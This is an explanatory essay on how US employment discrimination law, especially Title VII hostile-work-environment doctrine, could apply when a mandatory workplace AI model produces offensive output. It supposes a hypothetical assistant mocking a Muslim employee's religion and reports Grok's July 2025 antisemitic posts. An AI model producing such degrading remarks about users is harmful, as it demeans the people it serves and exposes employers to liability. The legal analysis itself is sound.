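# Employment discrimination law and the behaviour of AI tools at work

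## How employment discrimination law could affect an AI tool's behaviour

Employment discrimination law makes employers liable for certain kinds of unequal treatment at work. The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate federal statutes cover age and disability. Lawyers call these traits protected characteristics. Harassment counts as discrimination when it is serious enough and is based on one of these characteristics, and an employer that allows it to continue may have to pay damages.

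Some employers now require staff to use AI systems, and at least one has granted a religious exemption from such a rule, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work*. Staff who must use a system did not choose its manner or values. Usually the employer did not choose them either, because they came with the product it bought from a vendor, the company that develops or supplies the system.

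Suppose an insurance company requires its claims handlers to draft all their letters with an AI assistant. A Muslim handler asks the assistant to move her calls around Friday prayers, and the reply includes a joke about her faith. Over the next two months, similar remarks appear in a dozen other replies, including some drafts that have nothing to do with religion. She keeps screenshots and complains to the personnel department.

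After that, the company cannot claim it didn't know about the problem. If the law would make it liable for doing nothing, it has a reason to act. It might change the settings it controls, let her work without the assistant, or raise the problem with the vendor. The vendor's obligations depend on the purchase contract, which may require it to fix defects, include an indemnity (a promise to cover specified losses of the other party), or give the buyer almost no protection. If the vendor hears the same complaint from many customers, or from one whose business it needs, it has a commercial reason to change the model itself. That change would reach everyone who uses the model, including people whose employers never complained.

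Any of these steps can fail. She may not complain. A court may find the remarks too few or too mild, or decide that an employer is not liable for what software produces. The company may find it cheaper to excuse one employee from using the tool than to argue with the supplier, and a vendor with thousands of customers may ignore a complaint from one. As of December 2026, no published court decision appears to have held an employer liable because an AI tool it required was the source of harassment, so anyone assessing her case has to reason from related cases.

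### Three kinds of dispute about AI at work

Workers already sue over AI, but mostly over other issues, such as software that makes decisions about people. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports on a California lawsuit against Workday, a maker of personnel software. The plaintiff alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. The alleged injury is a lost chance of work, and the applicant may never see any text the software produced.

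Plaintiffs in such cases do not always have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Under *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, which contains Title VII's main prohibitions, they can also challenge a practice for its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and a business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has abandoned the disparate-impact theory, as Stemler and Prenkert (2026) recount in *The EEOC's Identity Crisis*, but it remains in the statute and private plaintiffs can still use it.

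Other disputes involve people using AI to harass someone. *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes two suits from December 2025. Collin Pearson, a Washington State Patrol trooper, alleges that agency personnel made and shared an AI-generated video of him kissing another uniformed trooper. Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, alleges that her station failed to deal with anonymous sexual deepfake images of her. These cases fit existing law fairly well, because a person did the harassing and used AI as the instrument. Schwanda Rountree, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that an employer can be liable even if it did not make the deepfake, and that she would look at what it did once it knew, or should have known, about the deepfake.

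The claims handler's case differs from both because the offensive remarks come from a product her employer told her to use. Nobody has made a decision about her, and no colleague has set out to insult her. This changes the remedy. When a trooper makes a degrading video, the agency can discipline him without changing the software. The insurance company has nobody to discipline, so the remarks will stop only if she stops using the assistant or somebody changes it.

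### What Title VII forbids

The statute prohibits employers from discriminating against anyone in the "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" because of a protected characteristic. It places similar duties on employment agencies and unions. It does not list software vendors, so most of the pressure on them would have to come through employers.

The prohibition does not mention harassment, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson* (1986) that it covers it. Mechelle Vinson, who had risen from trainee teller to assistant branch manager, testified that her supervisor had coerced her into sex over several years. The bank replied that Congress had been concerned with "tangible loss" of "an economic character", and that Vinson's promotions had all come on merit. The Court rejected that reading because nothing in the words "terms, conditions,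 or privileges" limited them to money. It also pointed to EEOC guidelines from 1980 and fifteen years of lower-court decisions.

In the earliest of those decisions, *Rogers v. EEOC* (1971), a Hispanic employee complained that her employer gave discriminatory service to its Hispanic customers. A federal appeals court held that this practice could make her own working environment discriminatory, although it concerned the customers and not her. The case is relevant to AI tools because it means a claim can arise from the way a business runs, even if no harasser singles the employee out. The comparison is limited, though, because the alleged discrimination in *Rogers* was the employer's own practice, whereas the insurance company never asked for jokes about Islam. Courts soon extended the principle to other protected characteristics, and by 1976 one had applied it to religious harassment.

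*Meritor* also held that harassment violates Title VII only if it is "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to change the employee's working conditions and make her workplace abusive. The Court quoted *Rogers* in saying that the "mere utterance" of an ethnic or racial epithet is not enough. One crude reply from an AI assistant would very probably not meet this standard.

Lower courts have turned all this into a checklist. The Sixth Circuit, in *Bivens v. Zep, Inc.* (2025), gives five elements. It is the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and its case concerned sex, but the list carries over to religion. The claims handler would have to show that:

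1. *She belongs to a protected group.* Religion is in the statute, so this gives her no trouble.
2. *She faced unwelcome harassment.* Under *Meritor* the question is whether her conduct showed that it was unwelcome, and a written complaint is good evidence. The company would want to see the chat logs, though. Users can coax a model into producing all sorts of things, and an employee who had asked for jokes about religion would struggle here.
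3. *The harassment was based on her religion.* Mockery of Islam looks like a straightforward fit. An assistant that is curt or condescending to everybody does not meet this element, however unpleasant it is to work with. Parker Poe, a law firm, makes the same point about managers in *What Does a 'Hostile Work Environment' Really Mean?* (2026): general unfairness, with no link to a protected characteristic, gives an employee no claim of this kind.
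4. *It created an environment that unreasonably interfered with her work.* It helps her that she cannot do her job without opening the assistant. It hurts her that a court may find text from a machine less threatening than the same words from a supervisor.
5. *The employer was responsible for it.* *Bivens* turned on this element, because the alleged harasser worked for a client, and the court's demand for proof of intent on the employer's part would be a serious obstacle for her too.

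The Supreme Court left much of the question of employer responsibility open in *Meritor*. It told courts to look to agency principles, the law on when one person is legally responsible for another's acts. It held that employers are not automatically liable for what their supervisors do, but that ignorance does not necessarily protect them. The bank had a complaints procedure that Vinson never used, but this did not by itself protect the bank, since the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the man she was accusing. An employer might be in a similar position if its only channel for complaints about an AI tool is the feedback button inside the tool.

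The U.S. Code also forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for opposing a practice that Title VII makes unlawful. If the company moved the claims handler to worse work because she had complained, it could face a second claim.

### Who enforces it

The EEOC has five seats, and no more than three of its members may belong to the same party. It is the only federal agency that can investigate and sue private employers for discrimination. A worker begins by filing a charge. The agency may investigate, try to negotiate a settlement, or sue the employer itself. It may also close the file with a right-to-sue letter, which lets the worker sue on her own.

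The EEOC seldom sues, and an employer is much more likely to negotiate with it than to face it in court. HRMorning's *New EEOC Report* gives 91,503 new charges of all kinds for fiscal year 2025. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on the merits in fiscal 2026 and found the number similar to the year before, so the agency files roughly one suit for every thousand charges. Of the $660 million that the EEOC secured for workers in 2025, $528 million came before litigation.

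The EEOC may not investigate such a claim at all. Covert (2026), in *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, describes a care worker in Pennsylvania who reported that a colleague had called her "colored" and who later lost her job. An EEOC investigator took up her case on 14 August 2026 and sent a right-to-sue letter five days later, without an investigation. Three people inside the agency and three employment lawyers told Covert that letters like this are increasingly common. This rests on six people's accounts rather than a count, but if they are right, more of the enforcement falls to private plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs need lawyers willing to take their cases, and a case is hard to finance when nobody has yet won on its legal theory.

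The EEOC also cannot make binding rules on what counts as harassment, because *§ 2000e–12* of the U.S. Code lets it issue only "procedural regulations" under Title VII. Its guidance documents lack the force of law, as the EEOC (2016) explained, but courts follow them when they find them persuasive. In *Meritor*, the Supreme Court called the EEOC's 1980 guidelines "not controlling" but still relied on them.

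On 22 January 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its most recent guidance on harassment. The 2024 document had gathered the commission's earlier statements and added newer matters such as digital harassment. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas had already struck out the sections on sexual orientation and gender identity, holding in *Texas v. EEOC* that the agency had exceeded its authority on bathrooms, dress and pronouns. Chair Andrea Lucas and Commissioner Brittany Panuccio voted to rescind the whole document. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal voted against, objecting that the majority could have cut only the parts it disliked and was instead "throwing out the baby with the bathwater", as WBHM reported in *Trump's EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections*.

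The vote did not change the law itself. When the EEOC (2026) announced the result, Lucas said that the statutes and the Supreme Court's precedents "remain firmly in place". Paretti, a Littler lawyer, notes in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* that state laws also still apply and that workers can still bring their own suits. But employers lost a statement of how the agency reads the law, and the EEOC lost the obvious place to add a passage on AI tools.

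A replacement might not last either. President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in early 2025. According to Stemler and Prenkert, Lucas then declared that the EEOC is an executive branch agency and must follow presidential directives. Its priorities may now change with each election. The statute and the courts are a steadier guide for a vendor deciding how to train a model that customers will use for years.

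### How a model comes to behave as it does

A vendor's options for addressing the claims handler's complaint depend on where the remarks come from. The model behind an assistant like hers first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, and it picks up contempt for religions along with everything else in that writing. The developer then trains it further. People or other models compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Many developers write down the rules behind these preferences, such as how to discuss religion or when to joke, and use the document in training and testing. All this happens before the customer sees the product, and redoing it takes time and money.

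Other controls act each time someone uses the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as to keep letters short, use the house style or avoid giving legal advice. Whoever controls the prompt can rewrite it in minutes, which can make the model's behaviour better or worse. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 after a change to its instructions. Filters are separate programs that check the text going into or out of a model and block what they classify as abusive, though they are better at catching slurs than condescension.

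The insurance company can change only part of this. In many business products it can add to the system prompt, tighten some filters, switch off features, or pick a different model from a menu. It cannot redo the vendor's training or rewrite the vendor's rules. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can train it further, but few insurers have the staff to do that well. The vendor may be similarly limited if it built the assistant on a model it rents from another developer. The vendor would then have to raise the complaint with that developer, under a separate contract, to get the model retrained.

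So the company's most likely first step is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to comment on users' religion. This might work, or mostly work, since models follow such instructions imperfectly and the underlying tendency stays in the weights. But a company that can deal with the problem for its own staff in an afternoon has little reason to raise it with the vendor, and the model stays the same for other employers' staff.

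## When an AI tool's output creates a hostile work environment

How hard the insurance company tries to fix its assistant depends partly on whether the claims handler could win in court. She would have to prove that her employer is responsible for a supplier's software, which is a separate question from the other elements of her claim. The closest precedents on those other elements concern a warehouse sound system, a prison officer's Instagram page and two supervisors at a trucking company. These cases help her on motive, but they also show how far a typical AI fault falls short on frequency.

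### Unwelcome remarks

An employee who asked an AI assistant for offensive jokes has little reason to complain about them. The chat log may also show that the assistant did nothing wrong in less obvious cases. If an employee pastes in a policyholder's abusive letter and asks for a summary, the assistant is doing its job when the summary repeats the letter's slurs. But an employee who asks it to move calls around Friday prayers has not invited offensive content.

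The log is harder to interpret once she suspects a fault. Suppose she re-enters old requests after the third remark to see whether it happens again. The company could say that she went looking for offence. A similar point came up in *Okonowsky v. Garland* (Wardlaw, 2024), a case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Lindsay Okonowsky, a psychologist at a federal prison, found an Instagram page full of sexist and violent jokes, some of them about her. Steven Hellman, a lieutenant who supervised guards in her unit, ran the page. When he blocked her, she opened a new account to keep watching it. A prison panel later advised her to stop looking at the page but also told her to report any further posts.

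The court counted the posts even though Okonowsky had looked for them herself. She had a good reason to look, since she feared that guards who laughed at her online would not help her if an inmate attacked. An employee who checks whether a known fault in an AI tool persists can draw on that case, but one who spends an evening trying to get past the tool's filters probably can't.

### Whether anyone has to mean it

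Title VII bans discrimination "because of" a protected characteristic, but perhaps nobody wanted the assistant to mock Islam. The Supreme Court's main statement on how to prove the link is *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998). Men on Joseph Oncale's all-male oil rig crew assaulted and threatened him. The Court held that Title VII covers harassment between people of the same sex, and it described evidence from which a jury may infer that sex was the reason, such as the harasser's use of sex-specific and derogatory terms or different treatment of men and women. The Court also warned against turning the statute into a "general civility code".

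Both kinds of evidence could exist when the remarks come from an AI tool. The remarks about Islam are specific to a religion and derogatory on their face. A comparison is also easier to make than with a human harasser, because the employee's lawyer could submit the same scheduling request a thousand times, changing only the reason for it, and count how often the tool responds with a joke.

The employer's best reply is that *Oncale* was about inferring a person's reasons, and software has no reasons to infer. The strongest answer is Judge McKeown's opinion (2023), also for the Ninth Circuit, in *Stephanie Sharp v. S&S Activewear, L.L.C.* S&S, a clothing company, let staff play music through powerful speakers across a 700,000-square-foot warehouse in Reno. The songs called women "hos" and "bitches", and one described a man drowning a pregnant woman in the trunk of a car. Some employees drove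 the speakers around on forklifts, so nobody could predict where the noise would be. Seven women and one man sued. They said people had complained almost daily and managers had defended the music as motivational for nearly two years.

The trial judge dismissed the claim about the music because it offended men as well as women and singled nobody out. The appeals court rejected both reasons, holding that harassment need not target the plaintiff and that offending both sexes is no defence. McKeown relied on *Gallagher v. C.H. Robinson Worldwide* (2009), in which the Sixth Circuit had said that such language degrades women "irrespective of the harasser's motivation". On that reasoning, the claims handler would not have to prove that anyone disliked Muslims, and the company could not defend itself by showing that the assistant also mocks Christians.

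*Sharp* is the best precedent for the insurance company's employee because the offensive words came from a recording. The songs were not written about the warehouse, and whoever played them may only have wanted loud music to work to. But people chose those songs, and managers who knew what was in them refused to turn them off. Nobody at the insurance company has chosen a joke about Islam before the first complaint. The comparison is stronger after that complaint, because the company then knows what its tool produces and still requires her to use it. *Sharp* also decided less than its reputation suggests. The court told the trial judge to reconsider the complaint, but it did not find that the music had created a hostile environment, or address any free speech objection to treating songs as harassment.

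Sometimes people disagree about what the words mean. In *Smith, et al. v. P.A.M. Transp., Inc.* (Judge Stranch, 2025), two African American truck drivers in Nashville testified that supervisors had called them "monkey" and "monkey ass", shouted at them and threatened to sack them or dock their pay. The trial judge thought the terms were not plainly racist, partly because one of the supervisors was African American. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that a term need not be racist on its face if a jury could infer a racist meaning from the history and the setting. Judge Readler, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, had asked ChatGPT what "monkey ass" means and cited its answer that the meaning depends on context. The majority replied that ChatGPT does not verify its sources.

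In *Racial Epithets and Title VII Hostile Work Environment Claims*, Harpalani and Waggoner (2026) conclude from the case that courts "cannot adhere to rigid categories of harassment". That would help workers with claims over AI output, because filters catch slurs more easily than insinuation, so much of the offensive output is likely to be insinuation. The court also held that abuse that is not itself racial, such as shouting and swearing, can count towards a claim when it accompanies openly racist remarks. So if the assistant mocks the handler's faith in some replies and is only rude to her in others, a jury might consider both.

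### Severe or pervasive

The test for a hostile work environment comes from *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993). Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company whose president insulted her in front of other staff and suggested that they go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not suffered serious psychological harm, but the Supreme Court held that such harm was not required. A plaintiff must have found the environment abusive, and a reasonable person must be able to agree. Courts consider how often the conduct occurred, how bad it was, and whether it interfered with the plaintiff's work. They treat threats and humiliation as worse than "a mere offensive utterance".

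Wardlaw, quoting earlier cases, wrote that the required severity "varies inversely with the pervasiveness or frequency of the conduct". Hellman made hundreds of posts in about five months, often several a day, and some were jokes about raping or shooting Okonowsky. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find her workplace hostile. The plaintiffs in *Sharp* said the music was constant.

An AI tool that goes wrong at random does not create this kind of environment. If a firm has 1,000 employees and each receives 40 replies a day from an AI tool, 250 days a year, the tool produces ten million replies a year. If one reply in 100,000 is abusive, 100 are abusive each year. That total would look terrible in a newspaper, but each employee receives only 10,000 replies a year and so can expect an average of one abusive reply every ten years.

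| Abusive replies | Whole firm, per year | Average employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | one in ten years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | one a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | ten a year |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | two a week |

Chance differences between employees don't change this much. If one reply in 100,000 is abusive, about 95 of the 1,000 employees would see at least one abusive reply in a given year, and about five would see two or more. Somebody would see three in a year only about once every six or seven years. Courts regularly say that offhand comments and isolated incidents are not enough unless they are extremely serious, and almost everyone in this firm has at most an isolated incident. The tool would have to be hundreds of times worse before the average employee had a plausible claim that the abuse was pervasive, and few firms would keep using a tool that bad.

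The calculation assumes that offensive replies fall evenly on everyone, but the claims handler's case suggests they may not. She had about a dozen in two months. At 40 replies a day, that is roughly one in 140, or some 700 times the firm's average rate. Chance does not produce a rate like that, so something must be triggering the replies, perhaps her name, her calendar, or a note the assistant keeps about her from earlier conversations.

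Suppose that ten of the 1,000 employees are Muslim and that the fault affects only them. The firm still sees 100 abusive replies a year and the vendor still measures one in 100,000, but each of the ten now gets ten a year. A vendor that tests its model only on average users would never notice this difference. A claim based on ten mild jokes a year would probably still fail in a federal court, but one based on ten slurs a year might well succeed.

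### What one reply can do

A single remark can sometimes be enough to create a hostile work environment. In *Smith*, Stranch cited decisions from two other federal appeals courts. The Seventh Circuit said in *Scaife v. U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022) that one use of an egregious slur can in some circumstances support a claim. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further in *Woods v. Cantrell* (2022). It allowed a case to proceed on one sentence in which a supervisor used both the n-word and "monkey" to an African American employee's face.

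The speaker's rank mattered a great deal in these cases. A manager's slur is more severe than a colleague's because the manager has power over the person he insults, as the Sixth Circuit said of Smith and Sneed. An AI assistant has no such rank, but it comes closer if the employer also uses it to score the employee's letters, assign her work or draft her appraisal, because the tool that produced the insult then also affects decisions about her job.

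Courts also consider whom a remark is about. The Sixth Circuit contrasted Smith and Sneed with the plaintiff in *Williams v. CSX Transportation* (2011), whose supervisor had used the word "monkeys" for two Black civil rights leaders, Jesse Jackson and Al Sharpton, and had remarked that Black people ought to return to their places of origin. Her claim failed on severity because the remarks were isolated, made over two days, and not about her. An assistant that inserts a racist generalisation into a market report is closer to *Williams*. One that directs a slur at the employee by name is closer to *Woods*, except that the slur in *Woods* came from a supervisor.

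Such a remark shouldn't be dismissed just because it arrived as text. Sneed testified that he mostly dealt with his supervisors through a messaging system in his truck, so some of what he complained of probably reached him on a work screen.

### Other people's screenshots

If the 100 abusive replies went to 95 different people, an employee who received one of them can rely to some extent on the other 99, provided that she knew about them. The best illustration is a case that some lawyers now wrongly describe as being about AI.

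In November 2018, Lillian Carranza, a captain in the Los Angeles Police Department, learned that officers were sharing a photo of a topless woman and saying it was her. According to the appeal opinion in FindLaw's *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, the photo showed a different woman with similar features. The opinion does not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *$4-million verdict for LAPD captain over fake nude photo shared by cops* (2022) had described the face as digitally altered, and WSHB's *Jury Awards $4 Million to LAPD Captain in Hostile Work Environment Case* later called the picture an "AI generated deepfake", which the opinion does not support. However the picture was made, the harassers were the officers who shared it and joked about it.

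No officer mentioned the photo to Carranza in a derogatory way. She knew about it from her lawyer and from a detective. The detective had overheard officers commenting on the woman's breasts, and he told Carranza that people were talking about the photo wherever he went. The city argued that this was too indirect. A jury awarded her $4 million, and in May 2025 the California Court of Appeal upheld the award because an employee can suffer from harassment that she only hears about. The court distinguished her case from those of plaintiffs who rely on remarks about other people that they didn't know of at the time.

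Whether an employee has a claim can depend on whether staff tell each other about the AI tool's bad replies. Suppose an assistant gives 100 employees one bad reply each. If they share screenshots of the worst ones in a group chat, each employee may know about dozens, which makes the work environment worse for all of them. If nobody shares them, each employee knows about only one and probably has no claim, even though the firm's records contain all 100. Those records may show what the employer knew, but they don't show what employees experienced.

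### A reasonable person and a machine

Under *Harris*, a court asks how the remarks would strike a reasonable person in the handler's position, because her own distress is not enough. Under *Oncale*, it must also take account of the social context. The company would argue that a reasonable person shrugs off an insult from software, because the assistant will not follow the handler to the car park, turn her colleagues against her or block her promotion. By contrast, Hellman was frightening in large part because his guards were supposed to protect Okonowsky from inmates.

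On the other hand, she has to open the assistant for every letter, whereas she can avoid an unpleasant colleague for part of the day. McKeown made a similar point about the warehouse, where employees had to put up with the music to keep their jobs. The assistant also has the company's approval in a way a rude colleague does not, because the company bought it and told her to use it.

The handler's position improves most if people at the company handle her complaint badly. When Okonowsky objected to the Instagram page, the safety manager and the human resources manager, who followed the page, both told her it was funny. The safety manager added that she should toughen up or get a sense of humour. The Ninth Circuit treated these reactions as part of the hostile environment and as evidence that the prison had failed to deal with it. So if someone in the personnel department tells the handler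 that software can't be prejudiced and that she should lighten up, her claim no longer depends entirely on a court's view of machines, because she also has a remark about her religion from a person with authority.

State law may give her more protection. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, under which Carranza sued, also uses the words "severe or pervasive". But in 2019 the legislature added that conduct can qualify if it disrupts a victim's "emotional tranquility in the workplace", and that a single incident may be enough. The court in *Carranza* refused to follow older cases that had set a higher standard. A claim based on a dozen jokes about Islam in two months would have a fair chance under California's standard.

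In California, though, employers could argue that an assistant's remarks are not harassment, because the state's courts describe harassment as bias expressed "through interpersonal relations in the workplace". Los Angeles failed with this argument against Carranza because officers had shared the photo with one another and people had then told her about it. The court called this a chain of interpersonal interactions. There is no such chain when an assistant writes a joke and only the handler reads it, so a California judge might doubt that the remarks are harassment even after finding them bad enough.

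### Grok in July 2025

The best-known example of severe output is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to hating white people. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users, some of whom had been goading it. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. The company said the update had led Grok to echo posts on X, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. One instruction had told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. News reports described anger among xAI's own staff.

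Suppose this had happened in an assistant that the 1,000 employees had to use. Sixteen hours is about two working days, in which each employee would receive 80 replies. If one reply in ten went wrong, each employee would get about eight faulty replies, as many as they would get in 80 years at a rate of one in 100,000. An annual average would not show that these replies all came within two days.

A Jewish employee whose surname set off several of those replies would have a stronger case on severity than the claims handler. The remarks would be vile and about her, and she would have done nothing to provoke them. The short duration would count against her. If the company switched the tool off on the second morning and told everyone why, most federal courts would probably see one bad episode that ended quickly. If it told staff to keep working while the vendor looked into it, her case would start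 to look like Okonowsky's, with managers who had seen the material and let it continue.

An employee who was not Jewish, or who saw only general praise of Hitler in a colleague's draft, would have a much weaker claim. Under *Sharp*, the remarks need not target her, but she would struggle to show that two days of them were comparable to the two years of music in that case.

### Workers whose job is to read the worst output

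Some people's jobs expose them to far more abusive output than office workers see. In January 2025 six people sued Scale AI, a company that supplies human feedback for training AI models, over work on its platform Outlier. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly 'Constant' Exposure*, an article on ClassAction.org, reports their allegation that they had to write or answer prompts about suicide, bomb-making and murder. One says that she had to find an image for a category called "Sex Related Crimes" and then write questions asking the AI how to hurt the woman in it. The plaintiffs say that they developed depression, insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that people who asked for psychological help were ignored or faced retaliation. They want to represent everyone who did similar work.

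Exposure like this is pervasive on any definition, but the plaintiffs in *Schuster v. Scale AI* sued for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law, not for harassment, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*. Title VII would have been a poor fit because it protects employees, and Scale AI had engaged these workers as independent contractors. Most of the material was also horrible for everyone, with no particular link to the reader's race, religion or sex. Courthouse News reported that two people who moderated videos for TikTok brought the same claims against its owner, ByteDance. ByteDance argued that workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work, barred the suit. TikTok also tried to hold one of the two to an arbitration clause in her contract with the outsourcing firm that had hired her, according to the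 same outlet.

For some of these workers, the material would relate to a protected characteristic. A Black employee, for example, might have the job of getting a model to produce racist abuse so that the developer can train it not to. She reads slurs all day, but her own prompts are meant to produce them. Courts have been wary of claims about material that belongs to the job. Proskauer's *Music as Harassment* describes a 2006 California Supreme Court case about an assistant in the writers' room of the television comedy *Friends*. She complained of the writers' lewd talk and gestures, and lost. The writers were producing a comedy about sex, and they had not aimed the talk at her.

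An employee whose job is unpleasant by nature can still have legal protection, and two Fifth Circuit cases about carers show its limits. In *Cain v. Blackwell* (2001), the court rejected the claim of a woman whose elderly, ill patient had propositioned her and used racial insults, because she had taken the work knowing what such patients can be like. In *Gardner v. CLC of Pascagoula* (2019), it sent to trial the claim of a nursing assistant whom a resident with dementia had repeatedly groped and finally punched. The outcomes differed largely because of the physical contact in *Gardner*, which a language model cannot make.

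The tester would probably lose if her complaint were only about the slurs she had to elicit. Her claim would be stronger if her employer gave the racist material mainly to Black staff, or if colleagues started repeating the model's lines to her at lunch. An ordinary claims handler, unlike the tester, was not hired to read offensive material, so her employer would struggle to argue that jokes about Islam come with the work.

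## Whether the employer answers for a source that is not an employee

Even if a jury agreed that the assistant's jokes had made the claims handler's workplace hostile, she would still have to show that the insurance company is responsible for them. Courts apply different rules to supervisors, co-workers and outsiders, and none appears to have decided which rule covers software. In most of the country she would probably have to show that the company knew or should have known about the jokes and did too little. In Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee she would probably have to show that the company wanted the jokes or was practically certain they would continue.

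### Supervisors, co-workers and outsiders

The Supreme Court settled most of the rules for employees in two 1998 decisions, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Owners, corporate officers and some senior managers are treated as the company itself, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *Bivens*, so the company is automatically liable for what they do. For everyone below them, the Court applied agency law, under which a company is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit while furthering its business. Sexual harassment furthers no business purpose, so the Court needed another basis for holding the company liable.

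A company is liable for harassment by its supervisors because it gave them their power. If a supervisor harasses an employee and then demotes her or docks her pay, the company is liable however careful it was, because he could not have done either without its authority. If he takes no such step, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. Co-workers have no comparable power over each other, so the company is liable for their harassment only if it was negligent.

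The Supreme Court has never ruled on harassment by customers, patients, suppliers or other outsiders. The EEOC's guidelines have covered such harassment since 1980 (29 C.F.R. § 1604.11(e)). Under them, an employer may be responsible if it knew or should have known what the outsider was doing and failed to correct it promptly. The employer's degree of control over the outsider also counts. The test is essentially the negligence standard for harassment by co-workers.

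The leading decision is *Lockard v. Pizza Hut* (1998), from the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states. A waitress told her manager that customers had sexually harassed her, but she still had to wait on them. The court held that the restaurant's operator could be liable, because customers are more like co-workers than supervisors and the employer "ultimately controls the conditions of the work environment". At least six other appeals courts and 32 district courts have cited the decision for its negligence standard, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that *Lockard* was wrong. The insurance company would be in much the same position as the restaurant if it heard the handler's complaint and told her to keep using the assistant.

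### Dunn and the macaw

The best authority for holding an employer responsible for something that isn't a person is *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (Easterbrook, 2005), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Lisa Dunn, a nurse at a 59-bed hospital in Illinois, alleged that Thomas Coy, the head of obstetric and emergency services, made life miserable for the women on the staff but not for the men. Coy was an independent contractor, and the trial judge ruled for the hospital, reasoning that it could not control him.

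Easterbrook held that the judge was wrong to treat the case as one of vicarious liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong. Under Title VII, he wrote, liability is direct, so the hospital answers for its own failure to provide working conditions free of discrimination. On that view, neither Coy's employment status nor the hospital's lack of control over him made a difference. Employers don't fully control their own staff either, but influence them through incentives and sanctions, which they can also use on contractors.

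He then supposed that a patient kept a macaw that bit and scratched women but not men. The hospital did not employ the bird and could not reason with it or punish it, but could keep it out of the building. If the hospital did nothing, it would be responsible for "the decision to expose women" to those conditions.

An AI assistant is much like the macaw in these respects. The insurance company cannot discipline the assistant, but it can stop making people use it. The company is arguably in a weaker position than the hospital, because it bought the assistant and ordered its staff to work with it, whereas a patient brought in the macaw. However, the macaw in *Dunn* was a hypothetical, which later courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

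The illustration, like the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about the warehouse music, also helps the handler if nobody meant the jokes. Easterbrook thought it irrelevant whether Coy intended to injure women, and he would have held the hospital responsible for the bird's behaviour even though no court could examine its motives.

*Dunn* also limits what the handler could recover for. Coy later pinned Dunn against a cabinet and tapped her cheek with a closed fist. Dunn complained, did not return to work, and resigned four days later. The court refused to hold the hospital responsible for the assault, partly because she had given it no time to respond. The insurance company could make the same argument about any remark that appeared before it had a fair chance to act.

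### How the Sixth Circuit arrived at an intent standard

Dorothy Bivens sold cleaning products around Detroit for the manufacturer Zep. The manager of a motel that bought from Zep locked his office door behind her and asked her for a date. She refused, and he let her out. When she told her supervisor, he moved the motel to another sales team. Zep later cut 23 jobs, including hers, and she sued over the harassment and the dismissal.

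In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that Zep was not responsible for what the motel manager did. Judge Readler, who would later consult ChatGPT in *Smith*, wrote the opinion. He argued as follows:

1. Title VII treats discrimination as an intentional wrong. Readler relied on earlier Supreme Court opinions, including a remark in *Ellerth* that sexual harassment "presupposes intentional conduct".
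2. A company can nevertheless be liable for what its staff intend. The statute defines "employer" to include "any agent", and agency law sometimes treats an agent's wrongful intent as the company's own.
3. The rules for supervisors and co-workers determine when this happens. A company that negligently lets one employee harass another takes on the harasser's intent.
4. A customer is not an agent. Agency exists only where both sides agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under its control, and Zep merely sold things to the motel.
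5. Without an agent's intent to rely on, the employee must prove the employer's own. She must show that it desired her harassment or was "substantially certain" that it would result from what the employer did.

Bivens could not show either, because Zep had no warning of how the motel manager would behave. She would probably have lost under the negligence standard too, since Zep reassigned the client once it learned what had happened.

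The rule covers harassment by "a customer (or any other non-agent)", which is broad enough to include software. Its intent requirement is also easier to meet than the word "intent" suggests. Readler argued that many of the negligence cases would have had the same result under his test. In *Crist v. Focus Homes* (1997), managers knew that a mentally ill patient kept grabbing nurses, and they did nothing. Readler thought a court could find that the managers were substantially certain the grabbing would continue. So even in the Sixth Circuit, an employer that knows about the harassment and sends the employee back anyway can be liable, whether or not it wants the harassment to happen.

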